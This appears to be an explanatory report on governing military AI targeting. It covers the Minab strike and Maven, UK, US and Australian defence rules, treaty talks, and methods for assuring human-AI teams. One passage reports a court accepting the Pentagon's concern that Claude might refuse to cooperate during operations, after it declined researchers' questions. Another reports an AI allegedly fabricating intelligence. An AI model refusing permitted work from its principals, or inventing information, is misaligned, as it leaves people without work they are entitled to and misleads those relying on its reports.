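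A fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations has reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack in strikes at Minab and Lamerd. Washington denies it, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The mission reached a conclusion about the state's responsibility and did not divide the blame between an analyst and a program.

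Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, also cites a report that US forces in the Pacific called off an operation to intercept a target after false information, allegedly made up by an AI, got into official intelligence. Nobody has independently established what happened. If the report is accurate, the incident is a useful contrast with Minab, because the AI invented the information and somebody seems to have caught the error in time. An inquiry into how they caught it could be as valuable as one into the school.

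Congress had little information about the military's use of AI even before the dispute over the report. House defence committee leaders were uninformed in the first days of the war, according to the NOTUS headline *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections for civilians.

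### Redesigned review

The War on the Rocks article accepts that armed forces cannot target at machine speed and keep their present form of review. It proposes redesigning the review and having allied governments agree now, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgements humans should still make.

The article takes its dividing line from British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser answers whether it should. Suppose intelligence finds an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. The strike would be lawful, but he is secretly in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave. No rule settles how to weigh a dangerous man's escape against the collapse of the talks, so the article argues that a person should decide and answer for the result.

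For the rest, the article proposes using more AI. Software could look up precedents, warn of an ally's objections, or generate legal, ethical and strategic arguments against every recommendation. The article concedes that checking a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that people may defer to the new checking software as they did to the original system.

Minab shows a further weakness. Whether a building is a school is a question of fact that belongs to neither adviser, and an AI opponent that read the same database would have had no grounds to object. The checker therefore needs a separate source of information. The Decoder reports a suggestion to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag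 anything that might disqualify it. There are no public figures on how many real errors these tools find or how many false alarms they raise.

### Direction before the final approval

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, agree with Bode that a final approval comes too late to give people control. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, they add that asking for approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that made the AI attractive. They would instead write the commander's intent into the software before the operation, as limits and priorities that bind every automated step.

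They express this in terms of signal processing, treating a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as mission aims and policy limits, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of A(f) to give S(f), the system's behaviour in practice. If a commander set the weight at 1 for the low frequencies and 0.2 for the high ones, mission aims and policy limits would keep their full influence, while the system would respond to new detections at a fifth of the usual strength.

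This is clear enough as an image of command, but the engineering is at an early stage. Annett and Giordano report no trial, and they do not explain how an officer would turn a written order into W(f) or how anyone would measure the frequency of a decision. They say they are working on it with fuzzy logic, a form of mathematics in which statements can be partly true.

Even if a commander's instruction not to hit schools had been built into Maven in January, it would not have saved the school in Minab, because the database did not list it as a school. An instruction to strike no fixed site unless an analyst had checked it against an image from the past six months might have saved it. Early direction therefore works when someone foresees the type of error. It also passes on the commander's priorities, whether good or bad. The intent in February was an overwhelming assault, and software that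 applied that intent at every step could have increased the pressure for speed.

The two proposals are more compatible than their rhetoric suggests. A rule about the age of images is a form of human direction set in advance, and someone still has to review the sites that fail it. Lawmakers are moving in the same direction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection.

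### Does slower review cost lives or battles?

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report that later calls for urgent attention to autonomous weapons, presents the military case for AI fairly. AI handles information at a scale no human team can match, which shortens the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle first gains an advantage. Lee (2026) reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the uses of AI. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it searches large amounts of data much faster than people do.

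The argument is strongest for targets that move or are about to fire. If a missile crew will launch in five minutes, a ten-minute review would finish too late to prevent the launch, and the missile could kill people. The argument also applies to fixed sites on the first day of a war, when an attacker wants to hit air defences and headquarters before the enemy can disperse.

A building can be checked before a war starts. Spending thirty minutes on each of 1,000 fixed targets would take 500 hours, or just over three working days for twenty analysts. The school in Minab had been visible from space for years. Reviewing it properly in January would not have delayed any missile in February, unless the order to attack came with less than a few days' notice. In that case, the haste was a political choice that the planners had to accept.

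Selective checks also limit the delay once fighting has begun, because only the flagged targets have to wait. In a hypothetical case where an independent checker flags 50 of 1,000 targets and an analyst needs 20 minutes to resolve each one, the reviews would take one analyst about 17 hours, or five analysts under four hours. The other 950 strikes would go ahead on time. A checker that flagged half the list would be useless at this tempo. The early-direction proposal avoids more of the delay because people do their work in advance, but it leaves no one to catch unforeseen errors.

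War on the Rocks adds that speed can also do harm, because a lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a community against the force. The article describes restraint as part of what holds Western alliances together. That is plausible but very hard to measure, and a commander whose troops are under fire could reasonably give it less weight than the author does.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Based on the published evidence, Maven supported those decisions at Minab but did not control them, so its role was permissible under his distinction.

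### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Anthropic tried another way of governing military AI, through its terms of use. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February, a day before the war began, that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain. He issued the formal decision on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label allows the government to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products. US forces nonetheless used Claude in the war with Iran, CNBC reported.

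The decision rested on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second statute, as the majority read it, requires no hostile motive. The court agreed that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that this could lead to deaths. The court had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals,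 and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use.

Both sides have a serious argument. An armed force can't base its plans on a tool that may stop working because its supplier disapproves. But a supplier that risks exclusion for setting any limit will probably set none, as seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October.

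The contract was also poorly suited to addressing the problems at Minab. Neither of Anthropic's exceptions covers a strike that people approved on the basis of an outdated record. Terms of use can forbid a purpose, but they do not determine how long an officer looks at a target or what she believes the software has checked. A supplier that wanted to influence those things would need to write training and record-keeping requirements into the contract and find a customer willing to let it check compliance.

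On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The designation remains in force for now. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

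## Defence rules that cover the people as well as the machine

A defence ministry can regulate how soldiers work with AI more closely than Anthropic's terms of use could, because it writes the rules its own staff follow. Britain, the United States and Australia all have rules for military AI, but the rules differ in how much they cover the people using it as well as the machine.

The British rules are the most detailed on this point. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a Joint Service Publication, which sets policy for the whole of British defence. It applies to all UK Ministry of Defence staff who develop or use AI, including the soldiers who operate it. It puts into practice five principles from the ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022): human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936 covers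 software that recognises objects in surveillance footage or suggests courses of action, so it would apply to a British sergeant who labelled vehicles. It does not cover public search engines or predictive text on phones.

### Who must do what under JSP 936

JSP 936 separates what staff "must" do, which is compulsory, from what they "should" do, which is recommended good practice.

| Subject | Who acts, and when | Evidence | Force |
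|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Project team, from the start | Assessment of the effects on everyone who uses the system or feels its effects | Must |
| Responsibility | Governance chain, and again when the context of use changes | Statement of where people exercise control and who is accountable | Must |
| Understanding | Project team, during design | Analysis of what each group needs to know | Must |
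| Understanding | Project team, throughout | Explanations suited to each group | Should |
| Teaming | Project team, throughout the system's life | Tests with users; analysis of how people and AI divide the work | Must |
| Training | Managers, until staff are competent | Training and supervision | Must |
| Training | Training planners | A plan that considers how users learn when to trust the system | Should |
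| Monitoring | Operating organisation, during use | Checks on the AI's performance and its operating environment | Must |
| Assurance | Board of each major organisation, every year | Statement of ethical assurance with auditable evidence | Must |

The column of actors is partly an interpretation, because many provisions state a duty without naming anyone to carry it out. Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who assigns the roles.

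The human-centricity principle requires a team to consider how the AI affects people, including civilians and the targets of military action, in every mode of operation. The sergeant's team would have to consider the farmers on the road. Despite its name, the principle does not cover the sergeant's own decisions to accept or reject the AI's output, which come under other provisions.

The responsibility provisions call for a statement of where people exercise control and who answers for the result in each agreed context of use. If the context changes, the organisation has to re-examine both. In the officers' account of Lavender, a lower threshold for marking someone as a militant would seem to be such a change, and so would a shorter check. But JSP 936 does not define a change of context, so a commander in a hurry could decide that the context had not changed because the software and the war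 were the same.

The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a system produced a particular output. It relies on testing for overall confidence, and requires teams to work out how much each group of people needs to know. Before Minab, a good analysis of those needs might have exposed the reported belief that Maven flagged old intelligence. Another provision, even more relevant to Minab, covers AI that advises an operator. It recommends, but does not require, that the team identify other sources of information so that it can see how much the AI influences her decision.

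The chapter on human-AI teams has stronger requirements. Project teams must involve users in developing and testing a system, and test with them again after engineers update the software or retrain the AI. They must also write requirements based on users' needs, with criteria for judging whether the system meets them. One criterion could be the share of wrong labels a trained operator catches, which is c in the formula for team failures. But JSP 936 would also allow a project to choose the time it takes to learn the menus.

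Teams must also analyse how to divide the work between people and AI. Bode objects that lists of human and machine strengths treat those strengths as fixed. The ministry partly meets this objection by requiring teams to do the analysis for every level of autonomy and to include people's role in keeping the system safe. For military equipment, however, the compulsory human-factors process comes from an older publication, JSP 912, which according to a footnote does not specifically address AI.

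The UK Ministry of Defence uses its strongest language about training. It says it is critical that users learn to calibrate their trust under different conditions, and essential that they practise unusual cases that strain the team and force it back to older methods. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little training of either kind. But in the paragraph on planning the training, the ministry says only that planners "should" consider calibration. The compulsory part is to train and supervise staff until they are competent, and in November 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role.

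### Where the assurance stops

Under JSP 936, projects with a critical or severe ethical risk go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or occasionally to ministers. Projects with a minor or moderate risk stay within the organisation that runs them. Staff base the rating on the risk that would remain if every safeguard were in place and working as intended.

When the safeguard is a person, a project team can underestimate a risk by assuming the safeguard will work. Suppose a program mislabels 1,000 vehicles in every 10,000, and the team expects operators to catch 90% of the errors. Only 100 wrong labels would get through, and the team might rate the risk as moderate. If operators catch only 30%, 700 get through, and someone more senior should have decided whether to approve the risk. The team would need to measure the catch rate to know who should make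 that decision.

The rules have a similar gap after fielding. Staff must monitor the AI's performance and check that conditions still match those of the tests, but they don't have to monitor how often operators accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. Software whose error rate stayed at 10% would pass, even if tired operators at a headquarters had stopped rejecting any of its outputs.

One sentence does require somebody to assure the overall behaviour of each team, case by case, where people and AI train together and learn from each other's behaviour. This is almost exactly what the thesis calls for, but it covers an unusual arrangement. The sergeant who checked everything twice on Tuesday and rushed on Wednesday was using software that did not change, so the duty would not clearly apply to her. Extending the requirement to every team that makes decisions about force would need only a small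 change to the text, but it would add a lot of work.

### How far it binds

JSP 936 is ministry policy, not an Act of Parliament. Staff must follow the compulsory parts, but a team that cannot comply with a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The covering note describes the publication as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. The policy applies to companies through their contracts, because ministry teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence.

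This flexibility is defensible because the technology changes every few months and a rule nobody could follow would teach staff to ignore the others. But it makes evidence of compliance more important, and outsiders can see little of that evidence. According to UK Defence Journal, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's progress report, says that every major organisation has appointed its Responsible AI Senior Officer. These appointments establish who is in charge, but not whether anyone has tested how operators behave. *Supporting Resources*, a guide produced for a research project with the government's defence laboratory, says that the second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available.

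The Defence AI Centre, part of the ministry, has since published a handbook of practical advice, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from developers and suppliers. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) goes through the directive's requirements and examines the difficulties of putting them into practice. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

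### The American rules

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

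Much of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems concerns the weapon itself. Developers have to test it under realistic conditions, and senior officials have to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also covers the people who use the weapons. The display has to show the system's status and make sense to a trained operator, and the armed services have to provide training and procedures. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war. The directive does not require anyone to count how often trained operators accept a wrong target.

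The 2023 edition replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense found that it had grown from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for approvals and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered another revision within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but no revision appears to have been published by late November. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, asking how Hegseth would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. Gallego (2026) was worried about American troops and allies as well as the targets, which is reasonable given that Patriot killed three allied and American airmen.

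The larger problem is scope, because a directive about weapons does not easily cover Maven, which helps people choose targets but launches nothing. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues more modestly for tightening the definitions, because people use "autonomous weapon" to mean several different things. The House bill, which would extend the rules to mission planning and target selection, is closer in substance to CSIS's position. However, widening the scope could overwhelm a review process built for a few new weapons a year, because it would have to handle software that changes every week.

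Other American documents govern how the military uses AI. Hegseth's "AI-first" memorandum of January 2026 required companies to accept that the military may deploy their models for "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That clause determines which uses a supplier may forbid, but does not address whether an officer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

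In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which it has not published. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes an expected change. But that change would leave the operator watching for rare errors, as Bode warned.

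In a narrower US memorandum dated 28 September, Hegseth told the department to speed up approvals for weapons that defend against drones. One of its principles, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, is that delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right people, permissions and training. Under the same memorandum, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, so the two principles will sometimes conflict. Some details may have changed, since Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later corrected recent guidance on the subject.

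### Australia's control models

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) is far shorter than JSP 936 and covers every kind of AI, from research to decommissioning. At each stage, one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is responsible for the AI. When the AI moves from the buyers to a unit, the Accountable Officer must document the transfer and the AI's risks and limitations.

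Its most useful idea is the control model, a description of how the user and the AI interact and how people keep control throughout an operation. Human in the loop and human-machine teaming are two examples. The Accountable Officer has to choose a suitable model and make sure users are trained in proportion to the risk. The officer receiving the tool has to learn the control model's limits as well as the software's.

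This makes the interaction part of what an official approves, which JSP 936 does less clearly. But the Australian Department of Defence does not specify what evidence would show that a model works. An officer could meet the requirement by writing "human in the loop" for the sergeant's post, whether the sergeant had twenty minutes or twenty seconds for each vehicle.

| Rule | The machine | Its use | Operators' behaviour |
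|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Tests, performance targets, monitoring | Control and accountability in each context | Tests with users and training, but no required error counts |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, clear displays, senior approval | Duty of appropriate care | Training and procedures, but no required error counts |
| Australian policy | Reliability for defined uses | Control model and Accountable Officer | Training in proportion to risk, but no required error counts |
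| January memorandum's supplier clause | Nothing | Any lawful use | Nothing |
| April targeting doctrine | Nothing reported | How forces choose targets | Calls for ethical guidelines without supplying them |
| September counter-drone memorandum | Faster safety and legal reviews | Existing rules unchanged | Success depends partly on people and training |

### Meaningful human control as a legal standard

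The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on meaningful human control, which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". This defines one flexible term with another. The American term, appropriate levels of human judgment, can differ from control in practice. An officer might exercise judgment by deciding at noon to release a weapon over a stretch of desert, but if the weapon picks its target at three, it is harder to say whether anyone had control at that point.

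Neither phrase is a rule of treaty law. Campaigners want a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control. If that term means having enough understanding, time and power, the Israeli officer known as B. was in the loop but, by his own account, did not have meaningful control.

Lawyers can fairly answer that courts already apply terms like "reasonable" that have no number attached. Courts can do this because thousands of cases have established what those terms mean. Few targeting decisions reach a judge, so the meaning would have to come from somewhere else, such as a list of the evidence a commander must keep. That list could reasonably start with how much time the operator had, what she could see, how often similar operators caught planted errors, and whether anyone could still stop the strike.

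### Can a weapons review cover a tool that recommends?

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

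The article covers methods as well as weapons, and a procedure in which software nominates people and an officer approves them in seconds might well be a method. The sergeant's software could therefore need a review even if a lawyer says it is not a weapon. The Australian policy requires personnel to ask lawyers at the earliest opportunity whether they need a review, and at what stage, but only for AI in a weapon system. Under JSP 936, every AI project must seek legal advice at the beginning, whether or not it involves a weapon, and the analysis of how people and AI divide the work also serves as evidence for legal reviews.

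A reviewer would need that evidence, because test results for the sergeant's software alone would not show whether its operators catch most of its errors or hardly any.

A review could still work if the lawyer approved the software together with conditions for its use, such as a minimum time for each target, a second source of information and trained operators. Breaking a condition would end the approval, so an army that replaced a full examination with a check of the target's sex would need a new review. Lawyers already approve some weapons only for certain settings. This approval would be harder for them to manage because a change in how a headquarters works leaves no trace in the software, so somebody would have to tell them about it.

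No redesign would let a weapons review settle whether a particular attack is lawful, because the review concerns a weapon or method in general, while the law of targeting governs each attack. A reviewer could have properly approved Maven in January 2026, and the school in Minab would still have been on the target list in February.

The counter-drone memorandum reflects pressure to make legal reviews quicker and lighter. Lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Ten days may be enough if someone has already run the trials. The exemption is risky because equipment that is not a weapon can still mislead a crew, as happened when such equipment gave the crew of the Vincennes a false radio code.

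### Duties for integrators

Integrators connect developers with users by installing software in a headquarters, linking it to databases and explaining it to the staff. Neither JSP 936 nor the Australian policy names them as a group, though both set duties that relate to their work. In Britain, models must come with information about their assumptions and known errors, and the outgoing Responsible AI Senior Officer must ensure that the receiving organisation has someone accountable. Australia's Accountable Officers hand over much the same information.

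All of this moves documents between offices, but the planner who uses the software may never read them. The proposal to give integrators duties would make someone responsible for getting that information to the planner. An integrator might have to record what the software does not check, find out whether the staff know this, and tell the developer when staff use the tool in unintended ways. An integrator would be well placed to find a misunderstanding like the one reported at Minab, perhaps just by asking the staff.

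An integrator paid by the supplier has a reason to describe the product favourably, and others can use the new role to shift blame. The integrator would also need the power to pause the software, since reporting a misunderstanding without it may only produce a record of having been ignored. The British ministry warns its organisations against unnecessary duplicate processes, and it could avoid one here by adding these duties to an existing post.

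### Talks in Geneva and elsewhere

International rules are much weaker. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting such negotiations, without success.

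*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so one objector can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. It keeps the subject in a forum that includes the main military powers but doesn't oblige them to do anything.

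A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) covers military AI more broadly, including tools that only advise. The summits produced a Call to Action in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in 2024. Both are voluntary, but they can influence national rules. The Australian government describes its policy as a way to implement both documents and a 2023 political declaration on military AI. The REAIM summits may matter more for the sergeant's software than the Geneva talks, which concern weapons that choose and attack targets themselves.

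### The case for prohibition

Some campaigners think better rules for operators fail to address the main problem, or make things worse. Human Rights Watch argued in *Killer Robots* (2021) that voluntary measures would "pave the way" for autonomous weapons to spread. The previous review conference had also failed to open treaty negotiations, and the United States had just offered a code of conduct instead of a treaty. Once a ministry has courses, certificates and an accountable officer for a weapon, the question of whether it should have the weapon looks settled.

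The cases in Gaza and Iran also suggest that rules about conduct are easy to loosen in a war, when the people who wrote them want more targets. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war the Israeli army dropped the fuller check of the names Lavender produced. A government that had given up a weapon could not respond to pressure by relaxing the rules for using it, because it would have no weapon, trained crews or procedure to shorten.

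The UK Ministry of Defence keeps no list of unacceptable AI systems. In its covering note to JSP 936, it argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a concept can be. The ministry has an interest in that forecast because it wants to buy the systems. JSP 936 does have prohibitions of a sort. Staff must not adopt AI whose assurance is too uncertain and must halt any system that presents unacceptable ethical risks, but the ministry makes these decisions itself, one project at a time.

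A treaty banning autonomous weapons, meaning machines that attack without human approval, would not have covered most of these disasters. People approved the strikes on Flight 655, the Tornado and the school in Minab, and by the officers' account they approved Lavender's targets too. Under such a treaty, governments might treat an officer's approval as proof that they had complied.

Conduct rules are also unlikely to be what makes these weapons acceptable to the governments that want them. The United States, Russia and Israel resisted a treaty without waiting for good rules on operators. If they would field the systems anyway, refusing to regulate conduct would give up some protection and do little to prevent the weapons' use. Human Rights Watch proposes getting past the deadlock by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind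 only the countries that joined it. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine ban, though supporters would say that it still stigmatised the weapon.

The two approaches are compatible in principle. Many of the 40 countries that wanted new law in 2021 wanted to ban some systems and restrict others. A state could give up autonomous weapons that target people and still regulate the software that advises its officers. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. To judge whether a weapon with an operator fits that description, an inspector would have to find out whether the operator could understand the target, had time to refuse it and sometimes did refuse.

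## Finding and testing the ways a human-AI team can fail

An inspector needs evidence about the operator as well as the weapon to check whether the operator has time to refuse a target and sometimes does so. Engineers often organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

### From a claim to its evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim precise enough that evidence could disprove it. "The software is safe" is too vague. For the sergeant who labels vehicles in drone footage, a usable claim, with invented figures, might be that a trained operator in a brigade headquarters, using version 4 of the software and handling no more than 60 vehicles an hour, accepts a wrong label for no more than 1% of vehicles. Whoever writes the case then divides this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

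| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software mislabels no more than 5% of vehicles | Tests on footage with known labels |
| Operators catch at least 80% of its errors | Trials with trained sergeants, including on night shifts |
| Operators handle no more than 60 vehicles an hour | Staffing plans and logs from the headquarters |
| Someone will notice if any of these figures changes | A monthly check of a sample of labels |

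The argument is the reasoning that leads from these rows to the main claim, and here it is mostly multiplication. If the software mislabels 5% of vehicles and operators miss 20% of those errors, the operators accept wrong labels for 1% of vehicles (5% × 20%).

Writing the argument down lets a reviewer look for flaws in it. Suppose the testers measured the catch rate by planting random errors, such as a bus labelled as a tank, and operators caught 95% of them. But the software's own errors mostly involve vehicles that look alike, and operators catch only 40% of those errors. The team then accepts wrong labels for 3% of vehicles, three times the limit, even though every test report was favourable. Testers can multiply the software's error rate by the share of errors operators miss only if both figures describe the same errors.

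A claim about the software alone would need only the top row, but a claim about the team also needs evidence from people, which is slower and more expensive to collect. Approving a claim about the team also means approving the conditions it works in, so if the headquarters halves its night shift, the case no longer holds, even if the software hasn't changed. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes AI as part of a larger sociotechnical system and observes that recent investment has gone mainly into the technology. It also warns that making AI effective can conflict with limiting the risks to the surrounding system.

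A case like this might have helped before the strike on the school in Minab, because its author would have had to state who or what checked the age of Maven's target records and find evidence of the check.

The people who write assurance cases usually want the system approved. They can support every claim with evidence that sounds relevant but is weak, and the case will omit any failure that nobody thought of. An independent reviewer can catch weak evidence by trying to refute each claim, but finding the omitted failures takes a more systematic search.

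### A method for listing the failures

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025), from the British company Synoptix, sets out a method for engineers to find failures of the team while the design is still on paper and changes are cheap. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project, which is further left on a planner's timeline.

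Their model of the team has two decision loops side by side, one for the person and one for the machine. Each loop repeats the steps observe, orient, decide and act (OODA), so they call the diagram OODA². They take the name from earlier work by LaMonica and colleagues. The loops may run at very different speeds. In the sergeant's case, the software receives a frame of video, compares it with what it learned in training, chooses a label and draws a box on the screen. Her own loop begins when she observes the box.

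The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes.
2. Mark every point where something passes from one lane to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of those points.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues offer two "lenses", or sets of questions. The first is about the person's intent, specifically whether she is using the output as the designer meant her to. Its categories are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The second is about the machine's behaviour and has six categories.

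| Category | Question | Possible sign in the sergeant's software |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | 95% of labels are right by day, but only 80% at dusk |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | It labels farmers' old army trucks as military |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | One clip gets different labels on two runs |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A label flips when a shadow crosses the bonnet |
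| Uncertainty | Does the system handle and report degrees of confidence? | A guess and a near-certainty get identical boxes |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the intended conditions? | Errors triple after the first snowfall, without warning |

These categories matter for the team because they affect the sergeant differently. She will notice a label that keeps flipping (discord), which wastes her time and may lead her to ignore the software (disuse). A bias that she shares is much harder for her to catch, because the label looks right to her. An accuracy test would miss this difference because it would count both as errors.

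Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller reads the sequence the AI recommends, and the analysts list three ways this could fail: the sequence changes too often, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long.

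They then trace the second failure. Its cause might be unusual traffic at the edge of what the designers planned for, or a sequence that changes with every small update. The immediate effect is lost time. If the failure keeps happening, one controller may stop reading the recommendations (under-reliance), while another may start accepting them without understanding them (over-reliance).

The output is a table with one row for each failure of each interaction, along with diagrams of how the important failures spread. Designers can use these to choose safeguards. For example, if a recommendation flips too easily, they can make the system keep its answer until the input has changed by a clear margin, though this also delays real corrections.

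A system with 20 interactions would produce a table of 120 combinations from the six machine categories alone, before anyone considers the person's intent. The paper gives no rule for ranking them and says that the tracing has to differ from system to system. It also reports no trial of whether analysts using the method find more failures than experienced engineers without it. The paper says the method should supplement ordinary safety engineering and human-factors work, and an accident in a Californian harbour shows why.

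### The boat that capsized its tow

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test, an uncrewed boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor Marina and threw the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson was asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction, but did not answer.

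*Project Maven*, a book by the reporter Katrina Manson, gives a fuller account in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Manson identifies the boat as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot vessel made by BlackSea Technologies, with autonomy software from L3Harris. The Navy declined to confirm the type.

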